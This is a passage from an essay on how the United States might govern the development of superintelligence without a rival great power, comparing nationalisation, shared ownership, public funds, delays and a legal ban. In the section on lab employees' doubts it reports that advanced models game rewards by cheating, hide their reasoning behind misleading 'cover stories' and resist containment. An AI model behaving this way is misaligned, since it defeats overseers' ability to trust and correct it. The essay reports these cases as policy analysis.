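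| Arrangement | Who owns | Who directs development | Who can block it | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalisation | Private shareholders | Executives, subject to government orders | The government | Shareholders, and the state through taxes |
| Open global investment | Investors around the world | Executives who answer to those investors | The company or its home government | Investors, and governments through taxes |
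| Restricted project | One project trains the models; separate companies sell them | The project, then each seller for its own version | Whoever oversees the project | Mainly the sellers |
| Sanders's public fund | The public and private shareholders, half each | Executives under a board with public directors | The fund, through its votes | The public and private shareholders equally |
| Small passive stake | Private shareholders, with a few percent for the state | Executives | Nobody new | Mostly private shareholders |

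### Control without ownership

Soft nationalisation is the closest of these to what the United States already does in other industries. Officials could use many tools on an AI company, each of which controls something different.

- Reporting rules and inspections give officials information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants.
- Board seats and a say over appointments give them influence over management. In 2008 a federal regulator took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced both chief executives.
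- Licences control development, if a company needs one before it trains a model above a certain size.
- Limits on advanced chips control how much computing power a company can use, and so how fast it can move.
- Export rules and customer checks control who may buy a system, and bans on particular uses control what buyers do with it.
- Background checks, secrecy rules and standards for data centres control who can get near the model weights.
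- Special taxes and "golden shares", which carry a veto over major decisions, control money and strategy.

A company can be subject to several of these controls at once and still belong to its shareholders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) gives the example of defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The government usually owns none of their stock, but it is their main customer, vets their staff and has its own employees in their factories. It also restricts what they may tell foreigners and can stop a foreign investor from buying control of them.

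These powers restrict the company to very different degrees. Inspections only let officials see what the company is doing, while a licensing requirement lets them block it. If officials can order the company to build a particular system or choose its chief executive, they can decide what it does. A government that relied heavily on orders and appointments would in effect be running a national project.

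Without a rival, a government can refuse to let a company proceed with much less risk, because no other country would take the lead during the delay. Ordering companies to build something is harder to justify, because the usual reason is that the country needs a weapon sooner than the market would supply one. Inspectors, security rules and training licences might therefore give the government enough control. The political difficulty is that officials would use these powers in large part because they fear China, and without that fear they might do very little until something went badly wrong.

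Like Aschenbrenner, Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up with very fast progress. But he suggests milder remedies than a chain of command: regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government staff inside the company, or a permanent oversight board.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, is more about ownership than regulation. Companies would still develop AGI, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them, and each company's home government would set the safety rules.

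In his main example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells three classes of shares. All three pay part of the profits, but they carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone in the world might be able to buy the one-vote shares. The others might be only for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares going to the founders. A cap of perhaps 20 percent would stop any one foreign country from buying too much.

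Bostrom offers these numbers only as illustrations, but much depends on them. Suppose AGI Corp sold 999 million one-vote shares to the public and gave its founders 1 million shares with 1,000 votes each. If every share paid the same, the founders would get a thousandth of the profits and just over half the votes. The company would have owners in every country, but a handful of people in California would control it. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be spread widely, but founders have little reason to agree to that unless somebody makes them.

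The American government could forbid AGI Corp to release a product, or stop it from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. The government would also promise not to use its existing powers to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. A dangerous step would therefore need the consent of both the company and the state, but this is a real check only if the two stay independent of each other.

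Bostrom argues for using companies because property law is old and well tested, whereas a new international body, such as one modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, might take years to set up. The world of mid-2025 was already fairly close to his model, since investors almost anywhere could buy stock in Google's parent company. He also thinks that rich and powerful shareholders will defend the company against a government that wants to seize it.

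Some of AGI Corp's shareholders will be the founders and early backers of today's AI companies. People who think those companies have been risking everyone's lives may find it hard to accept that the founders and backers should get a fortune for it. A government could reduce those fortunes by raising taxes on all very large incomes. This would not break a promise to leave AGI Corp alone, but the founders would keep their votes.

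Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects people will need to rethink government more deeply. But whoever holds the votes in AGI Corp at that point will probably have a lot of influence over what comes next, so the arrangement may matter for much longer than he intends it to last.

### One company or several

Bostrom describes a version with one company and a version with many, and doesn't choose between them. With many companies, competition lowers prices and speeds up progress, and no single board has too much influence. But a company that holds back a harmful product may lose the sale to a competitor. It may also be afraid to pause for safety work when others are only a few months behind.

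A single company could pause without a competitor overtaking it. To create one, the government might license only AGI Corp, make it harder for competitors to get chips, and let AGI Corp buy those competitors without enforcing competition law. These measures involve a lot of government intervention, even though the proposal relies on private property. The owners of the other companies could reasonably object that the government had done very little to protect their property rights.

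Bostrom doubts that China would currently close its own projects in favour of an American company, even one in which it could invest. But he can imagine other countries giving up if an American company's lead were so large that competition was "obviously futile". Competing would then only use up time needed for alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its makers intend.

Bostrom's scenario is close to the long-lead version of a world without a rival, except that he imagines one company far ahead of everyone. The United States could be far ahead of other countries and still have four companies within a few months of each other. In that case, competition between them would not be futile, and officials would have to pick a winner.

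The safety argument for a single company is that it can stop without a competitor overtaking it. If no foreign power is close, a single company might not be necessary, because the government can tell all the companies to stop at the same time without any of them falling behind the others. The absence of a rival makes a single company easier to establish but also removes much of the reason for having one. The argument for a single company is stronger if the government can't enforce a pause on several, for instance because it can't find out what they are training.

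The United States would also have less to gain from foreign shareholders if no rival great power existed. Part of Bostrom's reasoning is that a stake in AGI Corp gives a rival a better option than resenting the project or racing dangerously against it. The United States might still share ownership out of fairness, since a national project would leave about 96 percent of humanity with no stake, or because smaller countries with shares would be less tempted to steal the technology. But a president could ignore those reasons more easily than the threat of a Chinese superintelligence.

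### Whether investors could hold the government to its promises

Open global investment depends on a promise that the American government will be tempted to break. Bostrom admits that an AGI company could be more vulnerable to seizure than a defence contractor. Contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for taking their jobs.

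The protections he proposes range from public pledges to hardware. Treaties could guarantee foreign investments, and the company could keep some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil and mining firms do in unstable countries. It could also put data centres abroad, so that seizing the American ones would not capture everything.

The most unusual idea is a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and the company's American data centres would run only while at least four of those countries kept sending signed messages. It would take six countries to shut the data centres down by refusing to send them. No single foreign government could stop the project, and the US government could not seize it without risking a shutdown.

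One objection is that the American government controls the territory. Its police can enter the data centres, and its engineers could try to copy the weights or remove the switch before anyone abroad reacted. Congress can repeal a law, and a foreign court cannot send officers to enforce its rulings in the United States. Governments often keep promises of this kind because breaking them makes it harder to borrow or attract investment later. A government that had just seized superintelligence might not care about that, for the same reason Patel thinks it might stop needing its own citizens.

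In Bostrom's defence, the protections only need to make seizure slow, expensive and unrewarding enough that officials prefer to regulate. American law has also restrained presidents in serious emergencies, as when Truman had to give back the steel mills he had seized. This defence is reasonable while the company's systems are valuable but not yet decisive, and much weaker once they are powerful enough to help officials ignore a court.

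Without a rival great power, the president has a weaker excuse for seizing the company. But the company also loses a defence, since it could no longer use what Bostrom notes is a way to discourage politicians from shutting it down, warning about Chinese competition. Foreign keyholders would also be weaker. Denmark and Singapore might own 10 percent of AGI Corp between them, but neither could refuse the world's only great power if it demanded their keys. Investors would rely almost entirely on American courts and voters for protection.

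Overseas data centres also increase the risk of theft, because every extra country that has the weights is another place where someone can steal them. Bostrom recommends dispersal only as far as security allows. If the main foreign danger left is theft by smaller states and criminals, security may not allow much dispersal.

### One trainer, many sellers

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest a different split in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A single project could do only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. The project would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them (train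 them further for particular purposes) and compete to sell them.

So only one project in the country would train the most powerful models from scratch, and companies would still compete to serve the public. Hadshar and Davidson also consider limiting the project's right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in media companies. A project under these limits would be much less powerful than Aschenbrenner's, whether the government or a private company ran it.

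Their best guess is that a single project would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they describe themselves as very uncertain. A company in a competitive market sells its best systems because it would otherwise lose customers, whereas a protected project would sell them only because a rule required it to, and a later government could cancel that rule. They say they have not seen a convincing answer to what would make the project respect its limits "once it has huge amounts of power".

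The boundary between trainer and seller is also less clear than it was in 2024. Developers now get a large part of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of this happens after pre-training. A seller that did enough of it could turn a model that had passed its safety tests into a far more capable, untested one, so the rules would have to cover sellers' training too. If sellers received copies of the weights, thieves would have many more targets. The project could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let companies train there, but it would then control the machines that all its customers depended on.

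Several of Hadshar and Davidson's objections to a single project are about China. Merging the American projects might prompt China to speed up, try harder to steal the weights or blockade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it harder to pause. These objections don't apply if there is no rival, but neither does the argument that pooling America's computing power would extend its lead.

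The worry about a single project's power gets worse without a rival country. Today, a single Western project would still have Chinese competitors, whose researchers might notice if it exaggerated its safety or hid what its systems could do. Without China, it might be the only serious project anywhere. The alternative that Hadshar and Davidson mention therefore looks better. Several projects would continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A country without a rival has time to wait for that approval. This arrangement keeps several groups of experts who can check each other's claims, though it requires protecting more than one set of weights.

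They also suggest ways to stop one of these projects from pulling too far ahead. The leader might have to offer cheap access to models nearly as capable as its best, or sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best. Patel's case for private development depends on companies having similar abilities, which rules like these could help preserve. But selling weights, even to approved buyers, creates more copies to guard.

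### Public shares, and what they buy

In the United States, the most prominent proposals for shared control involve company stock. A share can give its owner money, votes or both, so Bernie Sanders's plan and the Trump administration's interest in stakes may differ, though people often discuss them as versions of the same idea.

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders estimates that it would start at $7 trillion, so the payout would be about $350 billion, or a little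 over $1,000 for each American.

The bill would give the public some control over AI companies as well as money. According to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them to the fund. The rule would cover every class of share, so founders could not keep control by handing over shares with few votes. The fund would also put directors on each company's board. They would have to promote the commission's goals, which include public safety and worker welfare, even when this hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

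With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a proposal that all the private shareholders supported, but it could not pass its own if they all opposed it. Private shareholders rarely all agree, and many don't vote, so the fund would often need only a few allies to win. The bill formally gives the fund a veto, which could easily become something close to control, although executives would still make most of the daily decisions about training.

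Trump has shown interest in the money. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in an interview that September Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories but said "I might" when asked about taking shares. He also praised the government's profit on Intel and repeated his opposition to AI regulation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes reporting that the 5 percent stake OpenAI reportedly offered would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. In an interview published by Newsday, Sanders called his plan and a return of 5 percent of profits "two very different things".

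The main problem with either kind of stake is that the government profits when AI companies grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that the government would be tempted to relax regulations and suppress competition. They cite Norway, whose public fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They say the stakes have not made the companies greener, and that dependence on the companies has held back the Norwegian government's climate policy.

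That objection is especially serious when there is no rival, because the great advantage of having no rival is that the government can slow AI down, and a large stake would give it a financial reason not to. Under the Sanders bill, a pause that halved the companies' share prices would also halve the annual payout, and voters would notice. The bill's supporters can reply that the commission must include public safety among its goals and that one seat is reserved for an expert in AI safety. But the commission must also consider financial solvency, and the members of Congress who choose the candidates will hear from people who want their $1,000 payout.

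The American Action Forum objects instead to the fund owning half of every competing company. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but its directors would all pursue the same goals. For ordinary products, this could mean higher prices and fewer new ideas. For superintelligence, some coordination might be welcome, because companies with the same half-owner could all agree to pause. But they would no longer be independent of each other or of the state. An owner with half the votes in every company should worry anyone who, like Patel, hopes that several strong companies will keep one another and the government in check.

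The bill also faces practical obstacles. Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and IANS (2026) reports that a congressional research study warned of constitutional challenges. Small stakes are easier to arrange, partly because some executives like them. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman was pitching one to officials well before Bernie Sanders announced his plan. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier suspect that AI billionaires expect to get more back in favourable policies than they give up in stock.

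They would pursue the two goals separately. They would share the profits through taxes, for example on the energy that data centres use. To gain influence, they propose a "public option", an AI model that public institutions build and run, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. The Swiss model Apertus is an early example. Its developers are open about its training data, and it complies with European copyright rules, but it is far less capable than the best private models. Such a public option could put pressure on companies to behave better, but it could not stop one from training a dangerous system.

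A licensing body with no financial interest in the companies could refuse a training run without reducing anybody's dividend, while taxes gave the public a share of the companies' earnings. Tax revenue would still depend on the companies' success, so the government would still be tempted to let them grow, but the officials who decided on training would not also be managing a $7 trillion investment. Combining licensing with taxes requires no foreign shareholders or public directors, and the extra time it takes matters much less without a rival. The regulator must be able to understand what the companies are doing and to refuse both them and the president.

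## The case for waiting when nobody is close behind

A regulator that can refuse one training run can refuse all of them. Without a rival great power, officials can't justify building superintelligence by saying that China would otherwise build it, so they have to ask whether anyone should build it at all, or at least whether anyone should build it soon.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. A newsletter from RAND, which published the study, compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is safest for themselves and both end up worse off. Both countries might prefer to slow down, but each fears that doing so would give the other a decisive edge. A country without a rival does not face this dilemma and can slow down without anyone else's agreement.

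Some company heads say they would accept a pause if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites two of them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, strongly supported an attempt at slowing down, provided that other countries did the same. Without a rival great power, the condition about other countries matters much less, and a government could meet the condition about companies by stopping them all on the same day.

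But a project can continue after the reason for starting it has gone. Patel told Aschenbrenner that many people on the Manhattan Project came to regret their work, and that they might not have built the bomb without a race against Germany and Japan. Aschenbrenner thought they regretted the technology rather than the project. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, and by then the project had a huge budget and a nearly finished weapon. AI companies and their investors would have commercial reasons to carry on even without a close rival.

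A government can wait by stopping anyone from building superintelligence for some years, or by letting companies keep working while it delays deciding who will finally be in command.

### When another year is worth it

A simple rule shows what the case for delaying the system depends on. It is only an illustration. Wait another year as long as

**R > B + W**

R is the risk of catastrophe that another year of safety work removes. B is the value of the benefits people lose by waiting. W is the extra chance that someone worse builds superintelligence first, multiplied by how much worse the result would be. All three need the same unit, so let one point equal a 1 percent risk of killing everyone alive.

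Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. R, the risk removed by a year of work, is then 5 percentage points in the first year.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, each year of delay loses 0.75 points through their deaths. Adding 0.25 points for lost wealth and comfort makes B equal to 1. Finally, suppose that a less careful developer building superintelligence first would be as bad as another 25 points of risk.

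| | With a rival | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed in the first year (R) | 5 | 5 |
| Benefits lost (B) | 1 | 1 |
| Extra chance that someone worse gets there first | 30% | 1% |
| Cost of that chance (W) | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Total cost of waiting (B + W) | 8.5 | 1.25 |
| Better choice | Build now | Wait |

Without a rival, waiting remains the better choice for five years. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, and the next four remove 3.75, 2.8, 2.1 and 1.6. A sixth year would remove 1.2, slightly less than the loss from waiting. The leader would therefore build superintelligence after five years, with a risk of just under 5 percent instead of 20.

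Whether waiting is better depends on what weaker states can do. In the first year, building at once is the better choice only if the chance that one of them builds superintelligence first is at least 16 percent. By the fifth year, a chance of a little over 2 percent is enough. A government therefore needs to be much surer that no weaker state will build it first to justify a long wait than a short one.

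The least certain number is how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk. If it removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk, R would be 1 point and the rule would favour building at once, even without a rival, because waiting would bring little progress. The rule can also end the wait too early because it covers only the next year. If the first year of research removed 1 point of risk and the second removed 6, the 7-point reduction would far outweigh the 2.5 points lost by waiting two years.

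*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem more carefully. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1 percent and to delay each new level of capability by no more than 12 months. The regulator makes the second promise only because there is a rival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

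In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all of a company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job at least 17. The regulator has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot both make the model safe enough and keep the delay within 12 months.

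Without a rival, the regulator can drop the deadline. If safety research were only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take almost six years. A country with a secure lead could wait that long, unlike a country in a race.

Gan also finds that one policy of doing safety research first would leave an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. They are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on that amount. Gan points out that a pause doesn't remove all the danger, because people keep using existing models.

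*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that a country may weigh its own interests only when choosing among those. Building superintelligence with a 20 percent risk of killing everyone would presumably be impermissible, however large the benefits. Waiting is more likely to be permissible when there is no rival, because it is less likely to lead to a catastrophe of another kind.

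### What a delay costs

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues against a long delay, starting from the fact that people are already dying. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is an expected 42 years, more than the 40 they have now. So if the only alternative is never to build it, people alive today would on average gain years of life as long as the risk of annihilation was below 97 percent.

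That figure applies only to never building superintelligence. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay is often zero if the initial risk is low, and typically a single-digit number of years if it is higher. So his argument is mainly against very long or permanent delays, and does not rule out the five-year wait in the illustration.

People also differ in how much they lose by waiting. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of dying within a year, and so loses about 5 points from a year's delay, not 0.75. A 20-year-old loses almost nothing, so the two could agree about every fact and still want different launch dates.

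In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. He notes that in his earlier work, even very long delays could be best for humanity if they made extinction less likely, because so many people could live in the future. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote its surgery comparison to support moving fast, although the calculation leaves out most moral and practical problems. The comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient accepts the risk of an operation only for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence accepts the risk for everyone.

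Delay also costs money. If superintelligence would raise the world's output by a tenth, each year of delay would cost more than $10 trillion. In Gan's scenario, under the policy that cuts the risk to 8 percent, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI over five years, and all of it in the first two.

Chips and methods also keep spreading while the leader waits. Gan assumes that a company's computing power quadruples every year. If that continued through a three-year pause, a project that once needed half of the company's computers would need less than 1 percent of them. The pause would make it easier for the company to start again, but also for a smaller organisation to catch up. Computing power would probably grow more slowly if companies could no longer train larger models, though they would still want chips to serve customers.

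A government can reduce this problem by choosing when to pause. Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means moving quickly to AGI, then pausing briefly before using it fully. Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a similar plan called "burn the lead". The United States would build up a lead of at least a year, make the most capable AGIs it could control, and then use the lead to have them do alignment research.

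Marsh prefers an agreement with China, partly because this plan could provoke a war and partly because it concentrates power at home. Without a rival, only the second objection applies in full. But the plan keeps a very capable system in a data centre for a year or more, where a weaker state could try to steal it. With an earlier pause, the system at risk of theft would be less capable, but researchers would have weaker AI to help them with alignment.

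### Doubts inside the laboratories

The people who see the strongest systems first are not sure that companies know how to use extra time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

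The sources gave two technical reasons for waiting. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story".

These sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But employees have a financial reason to want their companies to release products, which makes their doubts more credible. If they are right, the risk of building now is high. They disagree about whether waiting a year would reduce that risk much.

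OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe." Delaying a release is different from delaying the system, because a company that keeps a stronger model private has still built it. The public also loses the early access that Patel thinks would protect people.

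### A ban in Congress

In September 2026, two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed permanently forbidding anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, which goes much further than a delay. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

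The ban on superintelligence also covers AGI, because one of its two definitions of superintelligence includes any AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A company might not know that a model had that ability until after training it.

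Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear because its sponsors had not yet released the full text. The bill had not become law by December.

The pause is easier to defend than the permanent ban. It would end when the agency was ready, and it would give the government time to find out how dangerous the systems were. A permanent ban makes sense only if the risk will never fall far enough for the benefits to justify it, or if nobody can be trusted with the result. Congress could repeal the ban if safety research succeeded, but the bill would forbid some of the work that might show whether it had succeeded. The bill also depends on other countries, because it would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence worldwide. That would be much easier if no other country were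 a great power.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a long delay without a permanent ban. In its scenario, decisions by the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Without a rival, Washington could do much of this alone. But the scenario also makes AI research public and relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. A sole great power would not need a treaty with an equal, but it would also have no equal that could punish it for secretly breaking its own pause.

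### Putting off the choice of owner

Patel wanted to delay the other decision, about who should be in command. He called nationalisation "a one-way function", meaning the country could not undo it. Nobody knew how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI, so he wanted to keep AI private until there was better evidence.

Governments have often taken control of an industry and later given it back. President Wilson took over the American railways in December 1917, during the First World War, and their owners got them back in March 1920. Atomic energy is a closer example. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissionable material and almost all the plants that made it. In 1954 Congress let companies own nuclear reactors, and ten years later it let them own the fuel, though the government kept the weapons.

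Patel's point is stronger for superintelligence than these examples suggest. If he is right that a government with superintelligence could do without its citizens, they would have little power to make it give the system up. But private development also becomes irreversible if the government waits until a company has a system powerful enough to defeat the government. Waiting keeps both options open only while the state can still take control and citizens can still make it give control back.

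Aschenbrenner replied that he did not expect anyone to nationalise AI "tomorrow". He expected the government to act late and chaotically, as it had on Covid, with a crash programme to lock everything down once the danger was obvious. Ideally it would act early enough to protect the technology. The weakness of Patel's plan is that clear evidence of very fast progress might arrive only a few months before superintelligence.

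Without a rival, the government can avoid that problem by delaying the system once the evidence appears. It could let companies continue until AI was speeding up AI research by some agreed amount, then stop them while Congress decided who should be in command. A government in a race would have to make that decision while its rival was catching up. The plan still requires officials who can recognise the evidence and have the legal power to order companies to stop.

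In September 2026, RAND published a strategy called "Freedom of Action", which is largely about preparing for decisions like this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes it in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Under the strategy, the United States would spend money now so that it can choose between very different policies later. The government would invest in safety research and in ways to see what AI developers are doing, at home and abroad. It would build technology to verify agreements, train regulators, overhaul its security agencies, and prepare emergency plans.

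RAND identifies seven policies the country might eventually need. They range from leaving safety to markets, through American dominance or joint development with China, to a verified global halt. The most desperate is to build isolated settlements where some people might survive. The right choice depends on five uncertainties:

- how close AI is to being too dangerous to justify its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
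- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive advantage
- whether governments can suppress dangerous projects

The last three questions are easier to answer without a rival, because the United States would need fewer agreements, would already have a large advantage, and could put more pressure on smaller projects. But the lack of a rival would not help officials judge how close the danger is or whether people can live safely with superintelligence. Extra time might help answer those two questions, so the case for keeping options open remains strong without a race, even though RAND's stated purpose includes American "geopolitical advantage".

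Keeping options open doesn't necessarily mean slowing down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also want to preserve long-term choices, but their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI. Some options expire, however. Marsh notes that with every year that passes, officials would have more chips to find if they later wanted to verify an agreement. A register of chips would help with that, as would equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

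The government has taken a few steps of this kind. The Cairo Review describes an executive order from June 2026 that rejects licensing but creates a voluntary 30-day period in which officials can examine some models before release. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) also describes exercises run by RAND, in which participants advise a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. Practice could make a late decision less chaotic, but it gives the president no new legal powers.

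### Whether a late takeover would be lawful

A president who waited for clear evidence and then tried to seize the companies by executive order would probably lose in court. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. The Court ruled against him even though the United States was fighting in Korea and a strike was about to shut the industry down.

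Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. If Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority during a war, a president with no war and no rival would have an even weaker argument for seizing AI companies.

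The Defense Production Act would help less than its name suggests, but it could plausibly cover a dangerous AI system even without a foreign rival. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. President Trump used the Act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators.

The Defense Production Act gives a president limited power over companies. He can require them to fill government orders first, direct scarce materials and facilities to particular uses, and demand information, as Biden did from AI developers. He cannot use it to take ownership of a company, because the requisition power that Ackerman wants to restore has lapsed. A president might try to claim all of a company's computing power through compulsory contracts, but a court could well decide that this amounted to a seizure. Congress also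 has to keep renewing most of the Act.

Congress has much more power. It passed the Atomic Energy Act in peacetime, three years before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and a similar law for AI would probably be constitutional. However, the government had built most of the atomic industry with its own money. AI companies belong to private investors, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually the market price, when it takes private property for public use. Buying OpenAI alone at its March 2026 valuation would cost about $850 billion, nearly as much as the United States spends on its armed forces in a year.

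The government must compensate owners even when it seizes their property in an emergency. In 1951 the Supreme Court made it compensate the owner of a coal mine it had seized during the Second World War. Officials also couldn't easily pay less by announcing a takeover and waiting for the share price to collapse, because courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plan to take the property.

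Stopping the companies would be much cheaper than buying them, because governments can usually forbid a dangerous activity without paying the people who profit from it. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas ban alcohol without compensating a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value. Modern courts look more closely at an owner's losses and reasonable expectations, so a ban that wiped out an AI company might still lead to a claim. But a pause on training would leave companies free to sell the models they already had, so it would probably not count as a taking that requires compensation.

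If Congress wants to delay choosing an owner, it should pass the necessary law before the evidence arrives. The Cairo Review warns that a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly. Senator Marsha Blackburn has circulated a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, which the review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning. Marsh suggests a law that would let the government combine companies' computing power, but has little confidence in the idea because it could make a race with China more dangerous.

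Without China as a rival, the greater danger is that a president would use such a law when there was no emergency. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying in advance what evidence is needed, requiring someone outside the White House to confirm it, and making the powers expire unless Congress votes to extend them. It could also authorise a pause first and require a second vote before the government took command.

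## Whether public ownership makes development safer than regulation

Even if Congress had already authorized the government to take command of AI development, officials would need a reason to do so, and the one most people would accept is safety. Without a foreign rival, the only race left is between American companies, and one government has authority over all of them. It could merge them into a single public project with no competitors, or leave them separate and make them all follow the same safety rules. Public ownership is worth its drawbacks only if it prevents accidents that the rules would not.

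### Why competitors cut corners

The idea that fewer competitors means less danger has a simple mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that are each trying to build the first powerful AI. Their model works like this:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which can be anything from 0 to µ with equal probability.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
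3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

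If µ is large, teams usually differ a lot in skill, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If µ is small, almost any team can win by being reckless.

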